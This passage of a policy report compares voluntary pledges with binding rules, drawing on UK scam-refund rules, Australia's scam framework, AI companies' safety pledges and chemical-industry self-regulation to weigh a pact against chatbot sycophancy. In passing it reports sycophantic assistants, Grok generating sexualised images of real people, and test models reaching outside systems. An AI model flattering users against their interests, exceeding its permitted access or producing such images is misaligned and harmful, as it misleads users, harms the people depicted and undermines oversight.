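Most large banks signed, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and NatWest. By 2022 the code covered around 90% of relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. Monzo, Danske Bank and AIB did not sign, according to Which?'s *Which banks are worst at refunding fraud victims*. TSB did not sign either, but it offered its own refund guarantee.

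Each bank decided whether its customer was to blame, and the banks applied very different standards. The regulator found that some banks refunded victims automatically and in full, while others paid only part of the loss or accepted claims only in very narrow circumstances, according to LBC's *Banks’ performance in dealing with APP scam victims revealed by regulator* (2023). The Lending Standards Board reviewed the signatories twice, and most of the problems from its first review were still unresolved at the second, according to O’Connor's *Banks still not complying with APP fraud Code, finds Lending Standards Board*.

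The Payment Systems Regulator published the share of APP losses that each of the 14 largest banking groups refunded. These seven show the range.

| Banking group | Signed the code? | Refunded in 2022 | Refunded in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSB | No, but had its own guarantee | 91% | 88% |
| Nationwide | Yes | 78% | 87% |
| Barclays | Yes | 70% | 72% |
| Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland | Yes | 49% | 55% |
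| Metro Bank | Yes | 42% | 46% |
| Monzo | No | 22% | 17% |
| AIB | No | 10% | 9% |

Metro Bank, which had signed the code, refunded about half as large a share of its customers' losses as TSB, which had not signed. But signatories as a group refunded 68% of losses in 2023, while non-signatories other than TSB refunded 17%. Some of that gap probably reflects which banks chose to join, because a bank that already planned to refund victims gave up little by signing.

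The phrase "not to blame" caused much of the harm because it left the code's members free to judge their own conduct. A sycophancy pact to avoid "excessive" flattery would give AI companies the same freedom.

### From a voluntary code to a compulsory rule

Under the code, only the victim's bank paid refunds, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR publishes latest APP scams performance report for 2023*. The bank that held the scammer's account paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to check who was opening accounts. In 2023, £18,550 of every £1 million paid into consumer accounts at Skrill, a digital-wallet company, came from APP scams, compared with £67 at Barclays.

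Skrill was an extreme case, but smaller firms as a group had a fraud rate 41 times that of the 14 largest banking groups in the first half of 2024, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. A firm that received so much stolen money would have lost heavily by joining a pact that made it pay, so it was unlikely to join voluntarily.

In 2023 Parliament required the regulator to make refunds compulsory, and the rule took effect on 7 October 2024. It protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities that send money between British accounts through Faster Payments, the network for everyday transfers. It excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and disputes with genuine sellers, such as a complaint about a builder's poor work. The Bank of England introduced similar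 requirements for CHAPS, a network for large same-day payments.

If a woman sends £10,000 for the non-existent camper van and her bank accepts the claim, it must normally refund her within five business days. It may deduct up to £100, so she receives at least £9,900. The scammer's bank then owes her bank half of that, £4,950. Under the old code, her bank might have paid her the full £10,000, part of it or nothing, and the scammer's bank would not have been involved.

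Banks don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, although some choose to pay more. If a vulnerable customer lost £100,000, the sending and receiving banks would each owe £42,500, and the customer could still lose £15,000. More than 99% of reimbursable claims are below the cap.

A bank can refuse to refund a customer who ignored its warnings, was slow to report the scam, withheld information or would not agree to a police report, but only if it can show that the customer was grossly negligent. This is much harder than showing that the customer was partly to blame. The bank cannot refuse on these grounds if the customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

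### Refunds since October 2024

Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 54% of the money lost to APP scams before the rule and 65% after it. The increase was worth about £39 million a year to victims. Other published rates differ from these because they cover different firms or claims.

| Figures from | Losses counted | Period | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator | APP losses at the 14 largest banking groups | 2023 | 67% |
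| Frontier Economics | APP losses across the market | April 2023 to September 2024 | 54% |
| Frontier Economics | APP losses across the market | January to September 2025 | 65% |
| Payment Systems Regulator (2026) | Claims that firms accepted as reimbursable | October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% |

The first row can't be fairly compared with the third, which would suggest that the law achieved nothing, or with the last, which would suggest a large improvement. The 67% leaves out smaller firms, many of which refunded little, and the 88% leaves out claims that fell outside the rule. Nearly a third of the about 438,300 claims customers made in the first 18 months were out of scope.

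Firms still treated victims differently under the rule, with refund rates in 2025 ranging from 21% to 94%. Most firms that had stayed out of the code raised their rates, one by about 45 percentage points, but none refunded more than 45% of losses. Some of the spread comes from poor record-keeping and from payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which firms often include in their totals. Firms also used their discretion differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, while others never refused a claim for that reason.

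### Two ways to count losses

The effect on fraud itself is less certain. Frontier Economics estimated that the value of APP scams was 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, replied that APP fraud had risen by 19% in 2025. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, 22% higher than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

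The Frontier Economics and UK Finance figures can both be right, because they date scams differently. If a man pays a fake investment company in January 2024 and his bank closes the claim in July 2025, Frontier Economics counts the loss in 2024 and UK Finance counts it in 2025. The date of payment is better for judging the rule, which could not prevent scams that happened before it took effect. But Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims had reported within six months, so that recent months would be comparable with earlier ones. By one estimate, victims take up to 18 months on average to report investment scams, so the study missed many of the most expensive cases. UK Finance's total includes payments abroad and payments by larger companies, which the rule doesn't cover.

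Old scams are a weaker explanation for the increase in 2026. If a victim took 18 months to report a scam and the bank closed the claim in June 2026, the victim paid in late 2024, after the rule began. The number of cases also rose by 25%, and purchase scams, which victims tend to notice quickly, made up about 69% of cases. Fraud may really have fallen in the rule's first year and risen afterwards.

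### What the compulsory rule can explain

Refunds increased because the rule required firms to pay them. The fall in fraud could have other causes, and researchers had no unaffected group for comparison because the rule applied to all firms at once. APP losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting. Banks may have been preparing for the rule, which the regulator had finalised in December 2023. More of them had also begun checking whether the name a customer typed matched the name on the receiving account.

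Frontier Economics relied partly on differences between firms. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. The new liability would produce this pattern, because the firms with the most fraud faced the largest bills. However, unusually high rates often fall back without any new rule, which may explain part of the difference.

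Interviews strengthen the case for the rule. One firm that had never joined the code said the prospect of paying refunds had prompted its chief executive to lead a review of its fraud controls. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new detection software, holds on risky payments and clearer warnings. Banks that had already been refunding victims at higher rates said the rule had sped up existing plans.

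Publicity had much less effect. The regulator had published bank-by-bank tables since October 2023, but Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left banks that performed poorly. Firms mainly used the tables to compare themselves with rivals. A pact that only published each AI company's score on a sycophancy test might also change little, although switching chatbots is probably easier than switching banks.

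Some criminals seem to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on personal accounts from APP payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. This rise matters because the rule's measured net benefit is small. Fraud fell by £73 million, but firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If scams that take longer to report fell at the same rate, the gain grows by £18 million. If the rule also caused the entire £39 million rise in losses from payments abroad, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true gain is probably larger, because fraud would have grown without the rule.

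### The Online Fraud Charter

The refund rule makes banks and other payment firms reimburse victims of scams that often begin on other companies' websites. In November 2023 the British government agreed an Online Fraud Charter with large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and TikTok. The companies promised to verify new advertisers, remove fraudulent content promptly and share information about scams. The charter was voluntary and did not require companies that broke their promises to compensate victims.

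UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that voluntary measures have delivered "inconsistent results". The banks have an interest in saying so, since they pay the refunds and want technology and telephone companies to contribute. But their data offer little support for the charter. In 2025, 66% of APP cases began online. The share fell to 58% in the first half of 2026, but the number of online cases probably rose because total cases grew so much. If the share was also 66% in the first half of 2025, online cases rose from about 73,000 to 80,000.

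These figures don't isolate the charter's effect, because a platform could keep all its promises while criminals tried harder. They also overstate the platforms' share of losses. Online scams accounted for only a third of APP losses in the first half of 2026, the same share as scams that began with a call or text. Many online cases are purchase scams, which cost about £700 on average.

In a trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform, and detection of fraudulent advertisements rose by 30%. This suggests that closer cooperation could help, but the platform had no duty to continue it or to cover losses from the advertisements it missed. UK Finance now wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose stronger anti-fraud duties on platforms under the Online Safety Act.

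The Payment Systems Regulator has promised in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* to publish data by the end of 2026 on the platforms that fraudsters use most. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) scheduled a consultation for December on collecting such data every year, with a decision to follow in May 2027. The banks' experience suggests that naming platforms will achieve little unless Ofcom acts on the data.

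### Australia's voluntary codes

Australian banks announced the Scam-Safe Accord in November 2023. They promised to check the names on receiving accounts, strengthen identity checks for new customers, warn about or delay suspicious payments, and share intelligence. In July 2024 DIGI, a trade association for online companies, published a voluntary scams code for members such as Google and Meta. It covered removing scams, checking advertisers and cooperating with the authorities. Neither the accord nor the code required members to refund victims.

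Australians reported losing A$3.1 billion to scams in 2022 and A$2.7 billion in 2023, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, a government body. In 2024 they reported losing at least A$2.03 billion, a figure the Australian National Audit Office also uses. Reported losses therefore fell by about a third in two years, while banks and platforms were under no general duty. This is a better result than any achieved under Britain's charter.

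The pacts account for only part of the fall in losses. Losses started falling before the banks' accord could have had much effect, and the digital code existed for only the last five months of 2024. The government had also opened the National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 and started taking down fake investment websites, and telephone companies were already under an enforceable code on scam calls and texts.

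### The Scams Prevention Framework

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. The act sets six broad duties: companies must govern their anti-scam work, and prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. They must take "reasonable steps", according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). The government can write a more detailed code for each industry.

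On 28 May 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) announced that banks, telephone companies and key digital platforms would be the first industries under the framework. The draft had listed social media, search engines and instant messaging, according to the Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025). The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* reports that the draft left out dating apps and online marketplaces, although scammers use both. The maker of an AI assistant that recommended a fake investment would have duties under the framework only if the assistant counted as one of the listed services or the government added assistants to the list.

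All six duties carry civil penalties, and victims can also sue, according to Netcraft (2026). For the most serious breaches, the maximum penalty is the greatest of about A$50 million, three times the benefit from the breach, and 30% of the company's turnover while the breach lasted. The act also protects companies that block a suspected scam in good faith for up to 28 days while they investigate. Signatories of the Vienna accord asked governments for similar protection, but in Australia it comes with duties that a regulator can enforce.

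Suppose a man sees a fake investment advertisement on a social network and transfers $10,000 to the scammer. The table shows how each country would treat his loss once Australia's duties take effect.

| | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pay him | His bank, which recovers half from the scammer's bank | His bank, the social network or a telephone company |
| What he needs to show | That a scammer tricked him into making a payment the rule covers | That a company failed in its duties |
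| If every company took reasonable care | He still gets a refund | He bears the loss |

Under the British rule, as with the liability shift for chip cards, a bank pays without anyone having to prove it was careless. Australian victims face a harder task, but the law there gives social networks a reason to stop scam advertisements. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free complaints service, will handle disputes against all three industries, so victims won't need to go to court.

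The framework is running late. The law firm Ashurst had expected the obligations to start on 1 July 2026. By March 2026 the Treasury had identified 15 major and 16 minor delays, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The government was still consulting on draft codes in June, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Companies had to join the complaints service by 1 September 2026. Most other duties start on 31 March 2027, more than two years after the act passed, and the rest should follow by the end of 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*.

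Without waiting for the framework, ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, secured a A$35 million penalty against a retail bank for failing to prevent scams, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. A regulator with general powers can therefore act before a government finishes writing detailed codes, but a court case against one bank gives other banks less guidance on which precautions to take than detailed codes would.

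### Industry's objections to compulsory refunds

Payment firms had warned that customers would take less care if they expected a refund. In the rule's first 18 months, British firms refused only about 3% of claims on the grounds of carelessness, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. The low refusal rate is weak evidence, because some firms told Frontier Economics that the exception for carelessness was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. A January 2025 survey provides stronger evidence, since it found that only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed. People are unlikely to become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, though the risk could grow as awareness spreads.

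False claims also seem rare. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the claimant was committing fraud, although a few firms suspected they were missing other fraudulent claims.

The cost to small firms is a more serious concern. Total refunds across the market hardly changed, because the fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate, but the effect varied by firm. At most firms, refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three had larger increases, and one of them paid an extra 2.6% of its revenue, enough to hurt a young company with thin margins. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out or kept new ones from entering, but a single year is too short to settle that. A large bill may also be fair, since a firm that lets many scammers open accounts should expect to pay more.

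Firms also warned that extra checks would slow legitimate payments. Before the rule took effect, the regulator estimated that delays and other friction would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier Economics did not measure this cost, but it found that firms had increased checks mainly on riskier payments, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. One company that lets shoppers pay by bank transfer said additional approval screens might deter some of them, but the share who completed their payments stayed broadly stable.

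## What AI companies' joint pledges have delivered

British banks worked under a voluntary refund code for five years before a compulsory rule replaced it. AI companies still work mostly under voluntary commitments. Since 2023 they have made joint pledges on model safety, election deepfakes, child abuse and outside audits, with no penalties for breaking them. Researchers and campaigners have tried to find out what the companies did.

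### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. By July, seven companies had made eight commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

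The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model. In addition, they committed to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

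*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well all 16 signatories kept their commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

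The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Companies scored well where disclosure helps sell a product and poorly where it exposes their internal arrangements.

| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
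|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team real power | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the average could not exceed 21% if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest was 92.2%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but this overstates the industry's performance because many companies earned their points by not making such models at all. Four of the 30 indicators concern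 labelling, so a company could add up to 13 percentage points to its overall score by not making these models.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Only one of the eight required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. High scores are also weak evidence of compliance. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

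The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because the study had no comparison group of companies that never signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members, but they are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write safety documents. The first seven signatories scored 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

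None of the 30 indicators mentions sycophancy or emotional dependence. OpenAI scored highest, based on evidence from December 2024, and four months later it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### The Munich accord on election deepfakes

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies promised to fight AI-generated fakes meant to deceive voters. More than 40 countries were due to vote that year (Munich Security Conference, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, 2024). The signatories, which included Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, agreed to adopt "reasonable precautions" (PBS, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024), which left each company to decide what was reasonable. Three months later, policymakers and researchers were warning that they had seen too little concrete action, according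 to CyberScoop.

The accord contained eight commitments. Companies would develop tools to trace or label fakes, assess their own models, look for deceptive content and deal with any they found. They would also share lessons with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult civil-society groups and support public awareness.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, used the companies' reports to rate each commitment as met, partially met or not met. According to *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers read each company's answers and the web pages they linked to, assumed good faith and did not check the claims against other evidence.

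The Brennan Center (2025) judged that one company had met four commitments, partially met three and not met one. The company appears to be Adobe, since the comments refer to Firefly, its image generator. The company had not mentioned any existing evaluation of its models' impact and had no content rules that dealt directly with elections. Its transparency pages mostly contained policies and records of government requests.

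These ratings measure how well companies reported their work, so a company that worked hard but wrote only two paragraphs would score badly, and a good communications department might earn a company a higher score than its work deserved. Several signatories did not give a detailed account at all. The Brennan Center concluded that, because the accord did not require progress reports, many companies could enjoy the goodwill that came with signing without explaining what they had done. It also criticised the accord for leaving out civil-society groups and for giving no independent body a chance to audit the signatories.

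The feared flood of deepfakes largely did not appear in 2024. In December of that year, Meta said that AI-generated content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated on elections, politics and social topics during major votes. The accord may have contributed, but so may the companies' existing rules or a lack of interest among propagandists who already had cheaper methods. The signatories did not collect data that could separate these explanations.

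### The child-safety commitments

Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, organised a narrower pledge with All Tech Is Human, a network of people who work on technology and society. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists ten original signatories from April 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July.

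The companies promised to prevent their products from creating or spreading sexual images of children. Under the pledge, developers should keep abuse material out of training data, test models before release, host them responsibly and keep looking for misuse afterwards. Unlike the hash lists that GIFCT and the Internet Watch Foundation run, these rules apply to what a member's own product generates, so they come closer to what a pact on sycophancy would need.

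This pledge also required progress reports. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended one every three months, but only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to that, according to Portnoff's *Three-Month Progress Report*. The other companies, including those with the most users, chose annual reports. Stability AI, for instance, promised yearly updates from 2025.

Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) covered each of the pledge's principles for April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn announced the report in October 2025, eighteen months after the pledge's launch, and compiled it from information the companies supplied. Rebecca Portnoff, who wrote the quarterly report, works for Thorn, so the evidence that the pledge was working came from its members and its organiser. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) described the first year's results as "real wins". Thorn's staff know the subject well and can ask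 better questions than most auditors, but Thorn needs the companies' goodwill to keep them in the programme.

A promise to keep image generators from producing child-abuse material would be harder for outsiders to test than most promises, because a tester who gets a generator to produce it may be committing a crime. Authorised independent testers would need legal protection, which companies cannot grant one another by signing a pledge.

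Signatories can also change their policies because of pressures other than a pledge. In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share image-generation models, banned models and images that depict real people, the news site 404 Media reported. Civitai cited new laws and the demands of payment companies. The child-safety pledge it had signed did not require such a ban.

### Grok and the limits of a pledge

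In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often in replies to the women pictured. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

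xAI had not joined the pledge that most obviously applied. It was absent from the list of 11 companies that Thorn (2025) published in March 2025, and it was not among the 16 signatories of the White House commitments. X had signed the Munich accord, but that dealt with elections.

The episode fits part of the free-rider argument. A pledge among Google, OpenAI and others could not stop xAI, an outsider, from offering what they had agreed to refuse, and customers who wanted it knew they could get it there. But in the usual free-rider problem, the outsider shares the benefits of other companies' restraint. xAI instead attracted most of the blame, and the scandal may have made its rivals look careful by comparison.

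Signing would also have had a limited effect, because the Thorn pledge covers only harm to children, who appeared in fewer than 1% of the images by the campaign group's estimate. A signatory could have kept the pledge while its assistant digitally undressed millions of adults. *WIRED* had reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's assistants to alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis, although both companies had signed.

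xAI's record on another pledge does not suggest that its signature would have settled the matter either. The company was one of 16 organisations that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of them, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The highest grade the group gave was a B-minus, and six organisations got an F.

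Public authorities acted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day. Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the EU's law on online platforms.

xAI's first response, on 9 January, had been to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, which turned the abuse into a premium feature. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. By then two countries had blocked the assistant and Ofcom was investigating. Public anger and the fear of losing advertisers may have counted as well, but no pledge gave anyone the power to demand the change.

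### The "morally binding" accord of September 2026

xAI did sign the next pledge. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short document known both as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

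The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. A company should:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure they do not hack other systems;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix any faults;
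3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

This is more structure than the earlier pledges had. It resembles how large companies check their accounts, with a separate line of reporting to the board in case managers are reluctant to hear bad news. The concern behind it was largely security. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems.

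Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The accord's text allows that laws or regulations may follow, but Basu considered this reference vague (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

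The original document gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. SpaceX now represents xAI, which it owns. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports.

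These are the first deadlines in any of the four pledges that an outsider could check. But they only cover setting up audits. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, receive its findings two years later and still meet the deadline.

The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two companies could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might have helped design the controls it examines, or might agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do them, but her objection is sound. Target's data breach, which came soon after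 the company passed an outside assessment, supports it.

Another weakness is that the auditor will check each AI company against its own internal standards, due in December, whereas merchants that take cards must all meet the same security standard. An auditor can truthfully report that a company meets a low standard it wrote for itself. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and a planned standards body might eventually supply them.

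How much the accord helps users of assistants depends largely on the word "alignment", which usually means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model that flatters people against their interests is misaligned in that sense, so a company could cover sycophancy in the controls it announces this month, but the accord does not require it to.

### What happened to Responsible Care

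Chemical companies tried a similar approach long before AI assistants existed. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt codes on areas including pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

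Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They followed about 3,600 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the estimated norm for a plant of its size and line of business.

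King and Lenox compared members with non-members. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but they saw no sign that the programme had sped up its members' progress, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Figures for members alone would not have shown this. An association could truthfully advertise that its members had cut emissions by 20%, for example, even if similar non-members had cut theirs by 30% over the same years.

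They attributed this to the lack of sanctions. The association did not publish how well each company followed the codes, required no outside inspection at the time and had not expelled anyone for ignoring them. A company with a poor record could therefore join and benefit from the careful members' reputation while changing little. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Jennifer Nash, 2003) compared programmes in several industries and found that Responsible Care tended to attract the more polluting firms, while a forestry programme that did expel members attracted cleaner ones.

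Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger had mixed results. Both cover 1988 to 2001 and try to account for possible differences between companies that join and those that don't. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) found toxic air pollution 15.9% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants outside the programme, a worse result than King and Lenox's. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%.

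The difference makes sense if members act on a code when it also serves their own interests. An explosion destroys the company's plant, injures its workers and makes the news, so a manager has good reason to use whatever the association knows about preventing one. Routine emissions affect the neighbours and cost the company little. Sycophancy includes both kinds of harm. AI companies will want to prevent a suicide that ends in a lawsuit, and they might well learn from one another how to do it. Everyday flattery that leads someone to overrate a business plan is more like the emissions, because it harms the user but costs the company little.

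The chemical association later required its members to be certified by outside auditors. All these studies use data from before that change, so they are evidence only against promises without checks.

### What can be said for pledges

Pledges can be made quickly. The White House commitments took about two months from the first meeting with company heads, far less than Australia has needed to bring its scam law into force. A pledge can also cover companies in several countries without waiting for their legislatures to agree, and it lets companies try different methods before a regulator settles on one. This flexibility is useful for sycophancy, which has no agreed test yet. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the September accord "in many ways a positive step" but added that it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

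Even a weak pledge gives outsiders a standard to measure companies against. Without the White House commitments, Wang and her colleagues would have had to set their own standard, and OpenAI or Apple could have replied that it never agreed to it. Their advice for the next pledge, none of which needs a statute, was to state each goal precisely, say what evidence would count as meeting it, fit the duties to each company's business and require a public report, perhaps after six months.

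Critics answer that a pledge's speed is no advantage if it replaces law. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the companies' race could reduce the harm. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and he can point to the accord as an alternative. But Congress was deadlocked on legislation before the companies signed, so it is hard to show that the accord prevented a law from passing.

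The most practical argument for a pledge is that breaking it may count as deceiving consumers, and there is a precedent. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges over how it tracked users of Apple's Safari browser. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with a code written by an association of online advertisers. The commission could obtain that penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier case, so a first offender might have been treated more leniently.

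A case of this kind needs a promise specific enough that a prosecutor can show it was broken. That would be hard with a promise to take "reasonable precautions". A company would have a much weaker defense if it told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none, or if it promised to test every new version of its assistant for sycophancy and publish the results, then released one untested.

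## Conduct codes for chatbots in the United States and Australia

The AI companies' joint pledges barely cover how chatbots should treat their users, and two groups have tried to write more detailed rules, with a focus on children. In the United States, BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes, is drafting voluntary safeguards for AI companies. In Australia, trade associations wrote online-safety codes that a regulator can enforce, and these have covered AI companion chatbots since March 2026.

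### How American advertisers police one another

The American plan draws on a system that advertisers have used for half a century. The National Advertising Division, which dates from 1971 according to BBB National Programs' *Our Programs*, settles disputes about whether advertisements are truthful. Suppose a telephone company advertises the fastest network in the country and a rival thinks the claim is false:

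1. The rival files a complaint with the division, which can also open cases on its own.
2. The advertiser submits its evidence. The division's lawyers decide whether the evidence supports the claim and publish the result.
3. If the advertiser loses, it can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board, whose panels include people from advertisers, advertising agencies and the public.
4. If the advertiser refuses to take part or to follow the decision, the division can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate and sue.

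The division cannot fine anyone, but BBB National Programs, which runs the scheme, has put compliance with its decisions above 90%. That figure is self-reported and leaves out false advertisements that nobody challenged. Still, companies have kept bringing cases against each other for decades, which they would be unlikely to do if the losers usually ignored the decisions.

Rivals do much of the policing of advertising because a false claim takes customers from them. The makers of AI assistants could also police one another. A company cannot read a rival's private conversations with users, but it can buy a subscription, put the same 200 questions to both products and count how often each abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A company that had cut flattery and was losing users to a more flattering rival would have a reason to complain. Its complaint would require a new standard,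 because the advertising rules cover only what a company claims about its product.

Referral to the FTC would also be a weaker threat. The agency's leaders have consistently said that it will not be an AI regulator, according to the conference presentation *AI Companion Tech Governance* (Engle, Atleson and Evans, 2026). The FTC was studying how chatbots affect children, but Engle, Atleson and Evans thought the study probably meant that the agency would not take enforcement action soon. State attorneys general have been more active. Kentucky, for example, sued the maker of Character.AI in January 2026.

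### The AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative

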